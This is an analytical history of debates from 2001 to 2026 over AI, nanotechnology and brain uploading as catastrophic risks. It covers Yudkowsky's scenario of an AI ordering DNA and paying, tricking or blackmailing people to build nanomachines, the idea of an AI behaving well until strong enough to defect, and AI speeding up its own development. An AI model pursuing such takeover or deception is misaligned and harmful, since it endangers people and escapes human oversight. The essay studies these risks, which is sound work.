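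Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pointed out a weakness in this rule in a comment. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose to a group that didn't. He also thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. They can both be right, because the cautious group gains nothing by building a dangerous machine itself, but its caution protects nobody unless it can influence the other groups or finish a theory they are willing to use.

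A different reader asked whether Yudkowsky had reconsidered AI as the best route to a good future. The reader quoted a message from 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He had offered to contribute ideas if anyone would spend at least $100 million a year on it. Nobody was offering the money, and computer chips kept improving, so he kept AI as his goal but was no longer in a hurry to start programming.

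Readers of *Raised in Technophilia* also compared the two dangers. One reader, Lara Foster, thought a nanotechnology accident would most likely be small at first. A device might poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, and governments would respond with strict regulation. With a self-improving AI, people might not notice a problem until it was far more intelligent than they were. Another reader replied that self-copying machines could multiply too quickly for regulators to respond.

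Foster's argument is the better one for accidents. A replicator that can live off almost anything is hard to design, so cruder versions would probably fail first, where people could see them. But an AI that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. Her argument does not apply to a deliberate attack with molecular weapons, because the attacker would also try to avoid giving a warning.

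### Nanotechnology as an AI's tool

Until then, most of these writers had treated AI and nanotechnology as rival dangers, though Drexler had expected each to speed up the other. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he drafted in 2006 for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, made nanotechnology part of the danger from AI. Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate a disembodied intelligence because they picture it stuck inside a computer, waiting for slow human hands. He suggested one way for it to get faster hands:

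1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs.
2. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and post them to the customer.
3. It pays, tricks or blackmails somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that works in water, as a ribosome does, and takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker.
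5. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has mature molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take about a week from the moment the AI solved protein folding. The route avoids part of Smalley's objection, since Smalley accepted that molecular machines can work in water, but the last step would still have to get from those machines to stronger materials and drier chemistry. The one-week estimate is also doubtful. Some laboratories advertised delivery within 72 hours, so an AI that needed a hundred successive rounds of trial and error would take 300 days, however fast it could think. Yudkowsky's timetable therefore requires an AI that gets almost everything right from theory.

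If the scenario is possible, one can argue that AI is the greater danger without claiming that it is the more destructive weapon, because a hostile superintelligence would bring the dangers of nanotechnology with it. People might also have no time to prepare, since the research leading to the first assembler, which they expected to see unfold over decades, could happen inside a computer.

The chapter compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the first leads to about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. With an average of 1.0006, the process never dies out. A tiny difference in design could therefore determine whether an AI stalls or becomes a superintelligence, and its makers might not know in advance which would happen. The comparison assumes that the average stays constant, but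 it can fall from above one to below one if improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

How fast an AI could pull ahead matters for policy. Yudkowsky divided plans for reducing risk into three kinds, according to how many people have to cooperate:

- **Unanimous:** the plan fails if even a small group refuses to take part.
- **Majoritarian:** most of a large group has to act, such as most voters in a country or most countries.
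- **Local:** one group with enough talent, money and determination can do the job.

He thought that halting a technology was impossible because it required unanimity, that slowing one down was difficult because it required a majority, and that speeding one up required only local action. This was a more precise version of his earlier preference for supporting good technologies over banning bad ones.

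A local strategy would be easy if institutions could reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the Friendly ones power that people could take back. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the first AI to pass some threshold would decide what happened to everyone. In one of his examples, two AIs are in a close race. One solves protein folding three days before the other, gets nanotechnology six hours ahead of it, and uses its new machines to disable it. This resembles the arms race Gubrud described, with AIs in place of countries. A single project might then save the world if it was good or end it if it was careless, and the rest of humanity would have no part in either outcome.

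If projects advanced at a similar pace and no AI could overpower the others, laws and treaties would matter much more. His preference for local action therefore depends on the jump being fast, which he supported with analogies but no measurements.

Cheaper computing makes careless AI projects more likely. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that faster chips would let people build an AI without understanding it, but he opposed slowing them down at the time. In the chapter, he counted any technology that increased computing power as a net harm. He jokingly summed up the problem as "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Over thirty years, the minimum might fall from 160 to 140, and the share of people who meet it would rise from about one in 30,000 to one in 260.

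He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, for the same reason as in 2001, but he now counted only a Friendly AI as a win.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

Few people outside this circle had put numbers on the comparison. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire handed out at a conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. Participants, mainly academics, gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most types of disaster, they gave separate guesses for at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and the death of everybody. The table gives the median answers for six of the risks.

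| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied as the most likely causes, and the respondents thought the weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. Bostrom's 2002 list also ranked misuse of nanotechnology far above grey goo. AI was fourth on his list and tied for first in the survey, but different people made the two rankings, so the change does not show that anyone had become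 more worried.

The smaller disasters are more revealing than the tie. The respondents thought molecular weapons more than twice as likely as AI to kill a million people. But the median for extinction by AI is half the median for a million deaths, and the same as the median for a billion. For nanotechnology weapons, extinction is only a fifth as likely as a million deaths, and for nuclear war a thirtieth. Den Otter had argued in 1999 that people can hide from nanotechnology or fight it, but not from a superhuman mind, and these respondents seem to have thought much the same. (Each median may come from a different person's answer, so the ratios are only a rough guide.)

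Sandberg and Bostrom said that readers should treat the results cautiously. They did not report how many people had answered. They also left out blank answers, although some of the blanks may have meant "no chance at all". Counting those as zeros could easily have broken the tie. For example, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, the median is 5 per cent. If four others left the question blank because they thought the risk was zero, the true median is 1 per cent.

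The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. It opened with the launch of the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter, and he gave a talk the next morning. People tend to rate a danger as more likely when they have just heard it described vividly, a bias that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned. The survey is good evidence that an audience of academics took both technologies seriously in 2008, but poor evidence of how dangerous either technology was.

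The participants disagreed about what governments should do, just as people on the mailing lists had. Some advised against funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people got them first.

### The LessWrong dispute of 2010

By 2010 the question had become practical, because the Singularity Institute (SIAI) was asking people for money. That summer a LessWrong member called XiXiDu started the debate with *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which drew more than 500 comments. XiXiDu asked for evidence of several of the institute's apparent beliefs, including one about grey goo. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had expected a nanowar before 2015, replied that grey goo had nothing to do with the institute and told XiXiDu to read Drexler or Freitas.

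The dispute resumed in the autumn. On 29 October the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, an adviser to the institute, published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Three days later XiXiDu posted again. In the discussion, someone asked why nanotechnology was not more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, and therefore the bigger risk.

One member had no idea whether AI or nanotechnology was more dangerous, because that depended mostly on which was easier to create, but suggested two reasons to worry more about AI. The first was that the danger of grey goo is concentrated in a replicator's copying mechanism, whereas almost any mistake in a superintelligence might be fatal. The second was that the danger of a self-copying machine is obvious, so its designer would be very careful. The member found it easier to imagine an AI researcher who did not see the problem,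 and named Goertzel as an example. These are good reasons to expect more accidents with AI, but they don't apply to deliberate misuse, which was what most people feared from nanotechnology.

The sceptics' more basic complaint was that the institute's supporters overestimated the power of intelligence, since "many dumb risks" could wipe people out without any superhuman help. They also suspected that AI's danger came from nanotechnology. An AI that could only break into computers would be much less frightening than one with molecular machines, and people might protect themselves from it with the same sturdy infrastructure that would protect them from a solar storm. If AI needs nanotechnology to kill everyone, and nanotechnology can do that by itself, it seems natural to worry about nanotechnology first.

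That conclusion does not follow. People might be a century away from building assemblers that a superintelligence could design in a year, and in that case the danger from assemblers would arrive with the AI. But the sceptics were right that the two risks were linked. Anyone who thought assemblers impossible should also have lowered their estimate of the danger from AI.

The supporters answered that it was a mistake to analyse AI one weapon at a time. Fixing only the known holes in a piece of software does not make it secure. One supporter imagined a world where a car had run Drexler over before he thought of nanotechnology. People there would consider only cyberwar, decide that an AI hacker was not much worse than a human one, and overlook the worst danger. Chimpanzees could not have listed the methods that humans would use against them. An intelligent adversary can search for whichever method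 works, so it does not depend on any particular one.

The supporters' reply works if an AI has many promising ways to destroy humanity, or a few very good ones apart from nanotechnology. Suppose that it has ten independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If nanotechnology is one of the ten, ruling it out lowers this only to 61 per cent. But if nanotechnology has a 50 per cent chance and each of the other nine only 2 per cent, ruling it out lowers the total from 58 per cent to 17. The reply also requires the methods to be fairly independent, and they might all fail for one reason, such as the need for slow experiments that people would notice.

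XiXiDu's side objected that an appeal to unknown methods could protect the theory from any evidence. If somebody showed that nanotechnology was impossible, supporters could say the AI would use something else. By the same logic, people should fear invisible aliens. The supporters replied that nobody had a reason to expect aliens soon, whereas computers and neuroscience were visibly advancing. One supporter conceded that it would count against the theory if nobody could find a single example in which greater intelligence gave an advantage, but argued that nanotechnology, biological warfare and cyberwar were all contests of invention, in which intelligence is a great advantage.

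The same supporter went further and claimed that, although unintelligent dangers could wipe people out, only a superhuman intelligence with different desires was "guaranteed" to do so. That is too strong, since humans have been far more intelligent than chimpanzees for a very long time and chimpanzees still exist. But unlike a plague or a nuclear war, an adversary that wanted everyone dead would look for survivors on remote islands, and it could change its methods when the first attempt failed. Showing that unintelligent dangers can kill everyone therefore doesn't show how often they would, and the Oxford respondents had thought that most of them usually wouldn't.

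Another exchange reversed the earlier argument about which technology should come first. Someone suggested that people who developed safe nanotechnology first could use it to spy on AI projects and sabotage the dangerous ones. Someone replied that if nanotechnology came first, everyone would be dead before AI mattered, which another member thought rather pessimistic. Supporters of Friendly AI relied heavily on the argument that it might reduce all the other risks too. One sceptic objected that this would not help much if nobody could work out how to build one in time.

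In December the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a fundraising drive. According to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the technology executive Edwin Evans would match contributions up to $125,000. A commenter on *Other Existential Risks*, a LessWrong post from that August, had argued that AI might be the best use of extra money even if it was not the biggest danger, because so few people were working on it. The principle is sound, but it favoured AI over nanotechnology only slightly, because hardly anyone was paying for work on the dangers of molecular weapons either.

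## 2008 to 2016: whether uploading would be the safer road to superintelligence

By 2010 many people feared a hostile superintelligence, but nobody had shown how to build a friendly one. Some of them wondered whether the first minds in computers should be copies of people instead. Den Otter had argued for this in 1999, mainly as a means of personal survival. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, researchers at the Singularity Institute, studied whether this approach would make superintelligence safer for everybody.

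The idea was popular in their circle. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought uploading would be a safer route to general AI.

### The case for uploading first

Whoever programs a superintelligence has to give it good goals, and nobody knew how to do that. An upload would already have a person's goals, because the scan would copy them. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called uploads a "relatively known quantity" compared with AIs. People know a good deal about human psychology, so a project could choose its candidates and design its rules before the technology existed. It could also run the same upload many times from one saved state to learn how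 that person behaves in different situations. Salamon accepted that moral objections might prevent this.

The uploads could then work on AI safety much faster than biological people could. Salamon pointed out that the United States had been four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had a similar lead in uploading and could run its researchers a thousand times faster than real time, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

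Fast uploads would also escape Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the joke that faster computers keep making it easier to destroy the world. Uploads would speed up along with the computers they ran on, so to them computers would no longer seem to get faster. An experimental AI that ran too quickly for a biological programmer to follow might seem slow to an upload, which would make it easier to watch.

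Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, defended a similar position on LessWrong. He thought that a Friendly AI could fail because its designers had misunderstood one of many philosophical problems, or had made an assumption that looked harmless. The dangers of an upload that rose to power seemed to him limited and foreseeable, and he had at least an idea for dealing with each:

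| Danger | Dai's remedy |
|---|---|
| The person has bad values | Choose the person carefully |
| The scan or the model is inaccurate | Test the upload thoroughly before running it at human speed or faster |
| The upload's values drift as it lives longer | Return it to a saved state at intervals |
| Competition between uploads rewards worse values | Take over the world and form a singleton |
| The upload damages its values by modifying itself | Form the singleton first, then study self-modification thoroughly before trying it |

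The fourth remedy would create the situation that Bostrom had feared in 2002, in which one upload's preferences determine the whole future. It would also make the first remedy much harder to get right, because a decent life is only weak evidence of how somebody would use absolute power, and nobody could correct a bad choice of person once that person ruled the world.

Another reader doubted that the most careful uploads would get ahead, since others would put all their effort into winning. Dai answered that a major government might recognise the value of a large lead and set up something like the Manhattan Project. He found this more plausible than what a Friendly AI would need to succeed. His argument therefore depends on a government that is far ahead of everyone else and can be trusted with the result.

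### Which part of uploading would come last

Salamon's figure of 4,000 years depends on having enough spare computing power to run uploaded people a thousand times faster than real time. Whether a project would have that power depends on what researchers finish last: the scanning, the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model, or the computers.

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gives reasons to expect computing, scanning and neuroscience to advance at different rates. Computers improve because of a mass market unrelated to uploading. Scanning depends largely on research budgets. Extra money can easily buy more microscopes, but it is less effective at producing the missing ideas in neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and the cost of large scanning facilities were most likely to hold uploading back.

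If powerful enough computers are the last thing uploading needs, people will get years of warning. A mouse's brain has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human's, so emulating it takes a much less powerful computer. The roadmap estimates that researchers could emulate a mouse's brain 11 to 19 years before a person's, and a macaque monkey's three to five years before. If the last thing needed is a discovery in neuroscience, computers powerful enough to emulate a human brain will already exist when somebody makes it, and there may be hardly any warning.

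Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each case was by simulating 100,000 possible futures. Each simulation used randomly chosen values for the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future trend in computer prices, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Uploading arrived once the computing power, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Of the simulated futures in which it arrived, half had it before 2064.

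| What came last | Share of futures | Share using older price data | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 56% | 32% | Years of warning, and very expensive first uploads |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A sudden breakthrough, perhaps with many or very fast uploads at once |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Many uploads copied from few people |

The two columns of figures come from different historical records of computer performance and prices. Switching records is enough to make the sudden case the most common, so the model cannot be used to predict which case will occur. Sandberg advised taking its predictions with "a great deal of salt" because many of the inputs were his own guesses.

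The model is more useful for showing how much the cases differ. If computers are the last technology to be ready, running the first upload at normal speed costs between $1 million and $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience is last, $1 million might pay for hundreds of uploads, or billions in some of the model's futures. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results.

This is a problem for Salamon's argument. Suppose that sufficient computing power is the last requirement for uploading to be met, that the first upload runs at ordinary human speed, and that computers then double in speed every two years. During a four-year lead, that upload would experience less than nine years. It could experience 4,000 years only if a great deal of computing power was already available when the first upload became possible, in which case everybody else would have the least time to prepare.

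Some research also depends on experiments that can't be sped up. If waiting for them takes up a tenth of the work, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster. Four years would then yield about forty years' worth of research. That might still be enough to make AI much safer, but it is a hundredth of what Salamon's figure suggests.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) preferred the gradual case. They concluded that uploading would probably be safer if it happened sooner, because slower computers would reduce its impact. They also thought, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, because there would then be more uploads at the start. A larger and more varied group would be harder for one person to dominate. But finishing the neuroscience last would make the change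 less gradual, so the two preferences conflict.

A shock could come even if every part of the technology improved steadily. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that emulation quality has a sharp threshold. On this view, a slightly wrong emulation may be of little use, and a small improvement could then produce a mind able to do almost any job.

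In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) worried about what would happen without such a threshold. He wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used uploads were stable, loyal and humane. But gradual progress might first produce minds that could do profitable work and were none of those things. A company that waited for better ones would lose business to one that did not. So the case for uploading first relies on people copying a brain well enough to preserve someone's character before they can copy it well enough to make money.

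### Whether the leader would stay ahead

A careful project would also have to keep its lead. Shulman, Hanson and others argued about this in the November 2008 discussion of Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008). Shulman thought the first group with affordable uploads would get a vastly higher return on its research spending than anyone else, because it could rent computers and run copies of its best researchers on them, while its rivals would have to hire people. The group would also have good reason to keep the design to itself, because a buyer might copy it.

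Hanson replied that anyone with money can invest in research, and that companies that keep everything in-house are usually less efficient than companies that trade. The economist James Miller pointed out that if investors expected a rival to become profitable eventually, they would lend it all the money it needed. Shulman answered that investors would do so only while they trusted the courts to enforce their contracts.

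Hanson and Miller explained how a rival could pay for its research, but not how it could make up for lost time against researchers who think much faster than its own. Their objection is stronger in the gradual case, where the leader's uploads are slow and expensive and its advantage is small. The leader would also depend on rented computers, whose owners could withdraw them if they became frightened. Shulman recognised this problem and suggested ways for the leader to acquire computers without attracting hostile attention. Such secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check that the project was being careful.

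Miller also saw a danger in the years of warning that Eckersley and Sandberg later hoped for. In a post from the same month, he imagined a group spending $300 million on rented computing power to run a single upload, perhaps at a tenth of human speed. It would be useless as a worker but would convince everyone that cheap uploads were coming. Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions to get them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly, but each might take huge risks for fear that the other would rush.

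Hanson objected that people need not treat the matter as a total war, and that there need not be a race. Years of warning would give governments time to negotiate as well as compete. But the case for a careful leader assumes that being first brings enormous power, and governments that believed this would find it hard to hold back.

Eckersley and Sandberg argued that uploading would be comparatively safe if people could enforce their ownership of computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time was easy to steal. An ordinary thief who breaks into a data centre can take information or money, but an upload could fill the machines with copies of itself, which could then help it steal more computers.

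Eckersley and Sandberg drew the same distinction for openness. Publishing the software makes the technology safer if the computers that run uploads can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if their insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured open research because they saw some reason to think security was possible. This is almost the reverse of Dai's plan, which required one project to stay far ahead.

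### Armies of like-minded copies

Hanson's 1994 paper described copies that mostly acted in their own interest. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considered groups of related copies whose members would die for the group's aims, much as worker bees do for the hive.

Such groups would be very productive. People work much better when fresh than when tired or bored, so a company could save an upload at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for any job that took less than about an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, instead of trying to escape as copies that feared deletion would.

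Shulman gave several reasons to think that some people would agree to live like this. A soldier who would die for a country once might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on her life. Some people would see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. In one survey, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Even if very few people agreed, they could become the majority by being copied more often. If wages had fallen to subsistence, an upload that was 10 per cent more productive could pay 10 per cent more for computing time, and its competitors could no longer afford to run.

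A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman took seriously the possibility that an economy of uploads would double every few weeks, in which case even a short delay could be decisive.

Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagined a country that could completely destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to the retaliation. Ordinary people would be appalled, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism might regard the losses as no different from the deletions of a normal working day. Rebuilding from a tenth of the population takes about 3.3 doublings, so a superorganism that could build computers fast enough to double its numbers every three weeks would recover in about ten weeks.

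This weakens the claim that uploads would behave predictably. Someone who knows how a person behaves would still know little about how a billion copies of that person would behave together, particularly if their rulers had chosen the original for loyalty. Human armies and police forces have sometimes refused to fire on crowds because their members had different consciences. The members of a force made from one saved copy would all have the same conscience, and their commanders could test in advance what they would do. The commanders could also replace each member with a fresh copy before it had time to change its mind.

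Shulman thought the same features might also help keep the peace. Two hostile countries could set up joint inspection teams containing copies loyal to each side. Each country could let such a team search its territory, because the inspectors could send only short public messages and would regularly return to a saved state, forgetting any secrets they had learned. With enough of these teams, competing superorganisms might merge into a singleton that prevented both war and ruinous competition. Its police could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. Shulman therefore recommended choosing the first people to upload with great care, which was also the first item on Dai's list.

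### How uploads might stop being like us

The argument from human values applies to a new upload, but its values could change. Salamon did not regard a world of uploads as stable, and she warned that once people start editing brains, the results "can become inhuman fast". She compared the brain to "spaghetti code", tangled software that is hard to improve one part at a time. But evolution improved the brain by trying variations, and people could do the same with uploads, then copy any successful variation onto every available computer.

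Competition would push uploads to take risks. Suppose that each of fifty successive alterations makes uploads more productive but has a 5 per cent chance of damaging their values. The chance that their values survive all fifty is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. A cautious group could refuse every alteration, but in Shulman's market it might then be unable to pay for its computers. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom returned to his 2002 warning that such competition could gradually eliminate the kinds of life that people care about. Dai's saved states would protect an upload from drifting but would not stop less careful competitors from driving it out of business.

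Hanson was less alarmed by a competitive world, and his 2016 book *The Age of Em* is the most detailed account of one in which uploads, which he called "ems" (short for emulations), come first. In his forecast, most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people, selected by the market for their extreme productivity. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles roughly every month. Ems live in a few crowded cities and earn little more than it costs to run them. A busy em may make a copy that works for a few hours and then either ends or retires to a much slower life. Copies of the same person form clans, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders.

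As in the 1994 paper, biological people can no longer live on their wages, and only those who own shares or property grow rich. Hanson thought the ems would probably leave human property alone, because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own. He expected the age to last perhaps a year or two before something else replaced it. A typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more, but biological people would have very little time to respond to anything that went wrong.

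The book still describes many competing clans, whereas Shulman expected superorganisms to take control. Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, had linked Shulman's reasoning to the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. The disagreement matters because a world of clans would have many centres of power that could resist a bad ruler, but might have nobody able to stop competition from eroding human values.

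Hanson's forecast also depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the rest would take centuries. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly judged that the main obstacle to AI was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Uploading would avoid that search by copying the algorithms evolution had already found. But uploads would arrive first only if people could copy a brain before they found a good enough shortcut to AI, and studying the brain is one way to look for shortcuts.

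### The risk of getting brain-inspired AI instead

Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make uploading come first. She thought progress in computer hardware was hard to speed up, while brain imaging was easier to improve through automation. She considered neuroscience the most likely bottleneck, so she thought extra funding would do the most good there. But progress in all three would also help people build AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods, so a push for uploading might produce that kind of AI first.

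In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a whole one, might be the worst of the possible routes to superintelligence. Its designers would use pieces of the brain's design without fully understanding them, so the result could be harder to analyse than an AI built from clear principles. It would also lack the main attraction of an upload, because copying how the brain recognises objects or forms plans does not copy a person's kindness.

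*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving almost all the problems of uploading would be very good, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range. The 2008 roadmap had listed the use of partial results in AI as a benefit of the research.

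The best reply is Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that people could copy a brain without learning how it works. Even a complete map of a brain might be as hard to learn from as a huge program with no documentation. However, engineers need only one or two ideas from the map to improve their existing programs, and they can test those ideas easily.

Experts who considered this question were much less enthusiastic than the people polled in 2009. According to an encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG), participants at a workshop leaned very narrowly towards the view that speeding up brain emulation would increase the risk from AI. The two results are compatible, because somebody can think a world with uploads would be safer and still doubt that funding the research would lead there. Bostrom was also doubtful, and Open Philanthropy recorded him saying in May 2015 that mapping the brain's connections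 might speed up AI, would be fairly unlikely to lead to uploading, and might push AI towards brain-inspired approaches.

### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Even if uploads came first, somebody would probably build a superintelligent AI later. Salamon's reason was that if human researchers can design an AI, uploaded researchers can do it faster. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that people would then have to survive two dangerous transitions. If AI came first and went well, it could manage the arrival of uploading, so people would face only one dangerous transition.

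Bostrom had used similar reasoning to put AI before nanotechnology in 2002, but uploading is a harder case because it might also make AI safer. He thought an AI transition would probably go better if uploads came first, since they might understand the problem better and could think quickly enough to keep up. It was uncertain whether this would make up for the added danger of the uploads themselves.

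Suppose, with invented figures, that people have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of uploading, and that the uploads' help then gives them a 70 per cent chance of surviving AI. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Uploading first is therefore slightly better if the chance of surviving AI without uploads is 60 per cent, but slightly worse if it is 65 per cent, even though uploads would still make the AI transition itself safer.

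How much help the uploads must provide depends on how dangerous AI would be without them. The table uses a constant 90 per cent chance of surviving uploading.

| Chance of surviving AI without uploads | Chance needed after uploading to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 65% | 72% |
| 90% | 100% |

Even a small improvement in the odds would justify uploading first to someone who thinks AI would almost certainly be fatal. If people already had a 90 per cent chance of surviving AI, the uploads would have to remove the danger completely. Without using numbers, Bostrom similarly concluded that uploading first should appeal only to people who were quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

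Salamon mentioned another possible order, in which people use a limited and partly controlled AI to develop uploading, and the uploads then design a more advanced AI. Uploading would then not have to come first. But the first AI would have to be clever enough to solve problems that neuroscientists could not, and still be safe to use, so some of the danger would come before the uploads could help.

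The risk of ending up with brain-inspired AI makes the sum less favourable. Suppose that it offers a 50 per cent chance of survival, against 60 per cent for ordinary AI and 63 per cent for uploading followed by AI. If *p* is the chance that a research programme really does produce uploads first, the programme leaves people with a survival chance of

0.63*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*).

This is better than 60 per cent only if *p* is above about 77 per cent. In 2015 Bostrom judged that brain mapping was fairly unlikely to lead to uploading, which implies a much lower *p*, at least for that kind of research. On these numbers, a person could believe that uploads would make the world safer and still have good reason not to fund the attempt.

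## 2017 to 2026: AI arrives first

While a few researchers debated whether to fund uploading, companies built powerful AI without it. By December 2026 neither uploading nor molecular nanotechnology was close. Nobody had built a superintelligence either, but there was no longer much doubt that advanced AI would come before the other two.

### The old forecasts and the present facts

In 1999 and 2000, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at the same pace and none of the others came first. The table compares his dates with the situation in December 2026.

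| Technology | Forecast in 1999 and 2000 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | First assembler in 2015, later revised to about 2010; nanowar before 2015 | No assembler and no molecular weapons. Physicists can place single atoms with scanning probes, and biochemists can design new proteins and fold DNA into chosen shapes. |
| Superhuman AI | 2020 | No superintelligence. AI agents write software, break into computer systems and speed up the development of their successors. |
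| Uploading | 2040 for the first person, 2060 for ordinary people | Complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain, a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and crude working models of the fly. |

The forecast for nanotechnology was too early by at least eleven years and the one for AI by at least six. The date forecast for uploading has not yet arrived. The Singularity Institute was more optimistic about its own AI, and in October 2000 its website gave 2008 or 2010 as the most likely date for it to surpass people. Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

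Yudkowsky had imagined a seed AI rewriting its own source code. So far, AI has played a more limited part in its own development. METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying how the AI company Anthropic uses its own models in research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. People still direct the research and mostly use the models as assistants.

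Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is consistent with the much lower figure of 1.9 if AI makes about half the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, because the overall speedup is 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/12), where *f* is the share of work that AI speeds up. The comparison is rough, since the figures cover different periods and people judge their own productivity poorly. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

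Brain research has also advanced, from a much lower starting point. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple rule for firing. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons real flies use to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and ate. However, the brain model mostly chose among movements that separate software carried out. Under the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues use, an emulation has to run on the brain's own rules, so a model that treats all neurons alike doesn't qualify.

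In April 2025, the MICrONS project published the largest detailed map of a mammal's brain tissue that also includes the cells' activity. It covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and contains about 500 million synapses. The researchers had recorded tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain is more than a million times larger than the mapped tissue. If the volume that researchers could map doubled every year, they would need about 20 years, until around 2045, to map a whole human brain. That is five years after Yudkowsky's date for the first upload, and they would still have to turn the map into a working mind.

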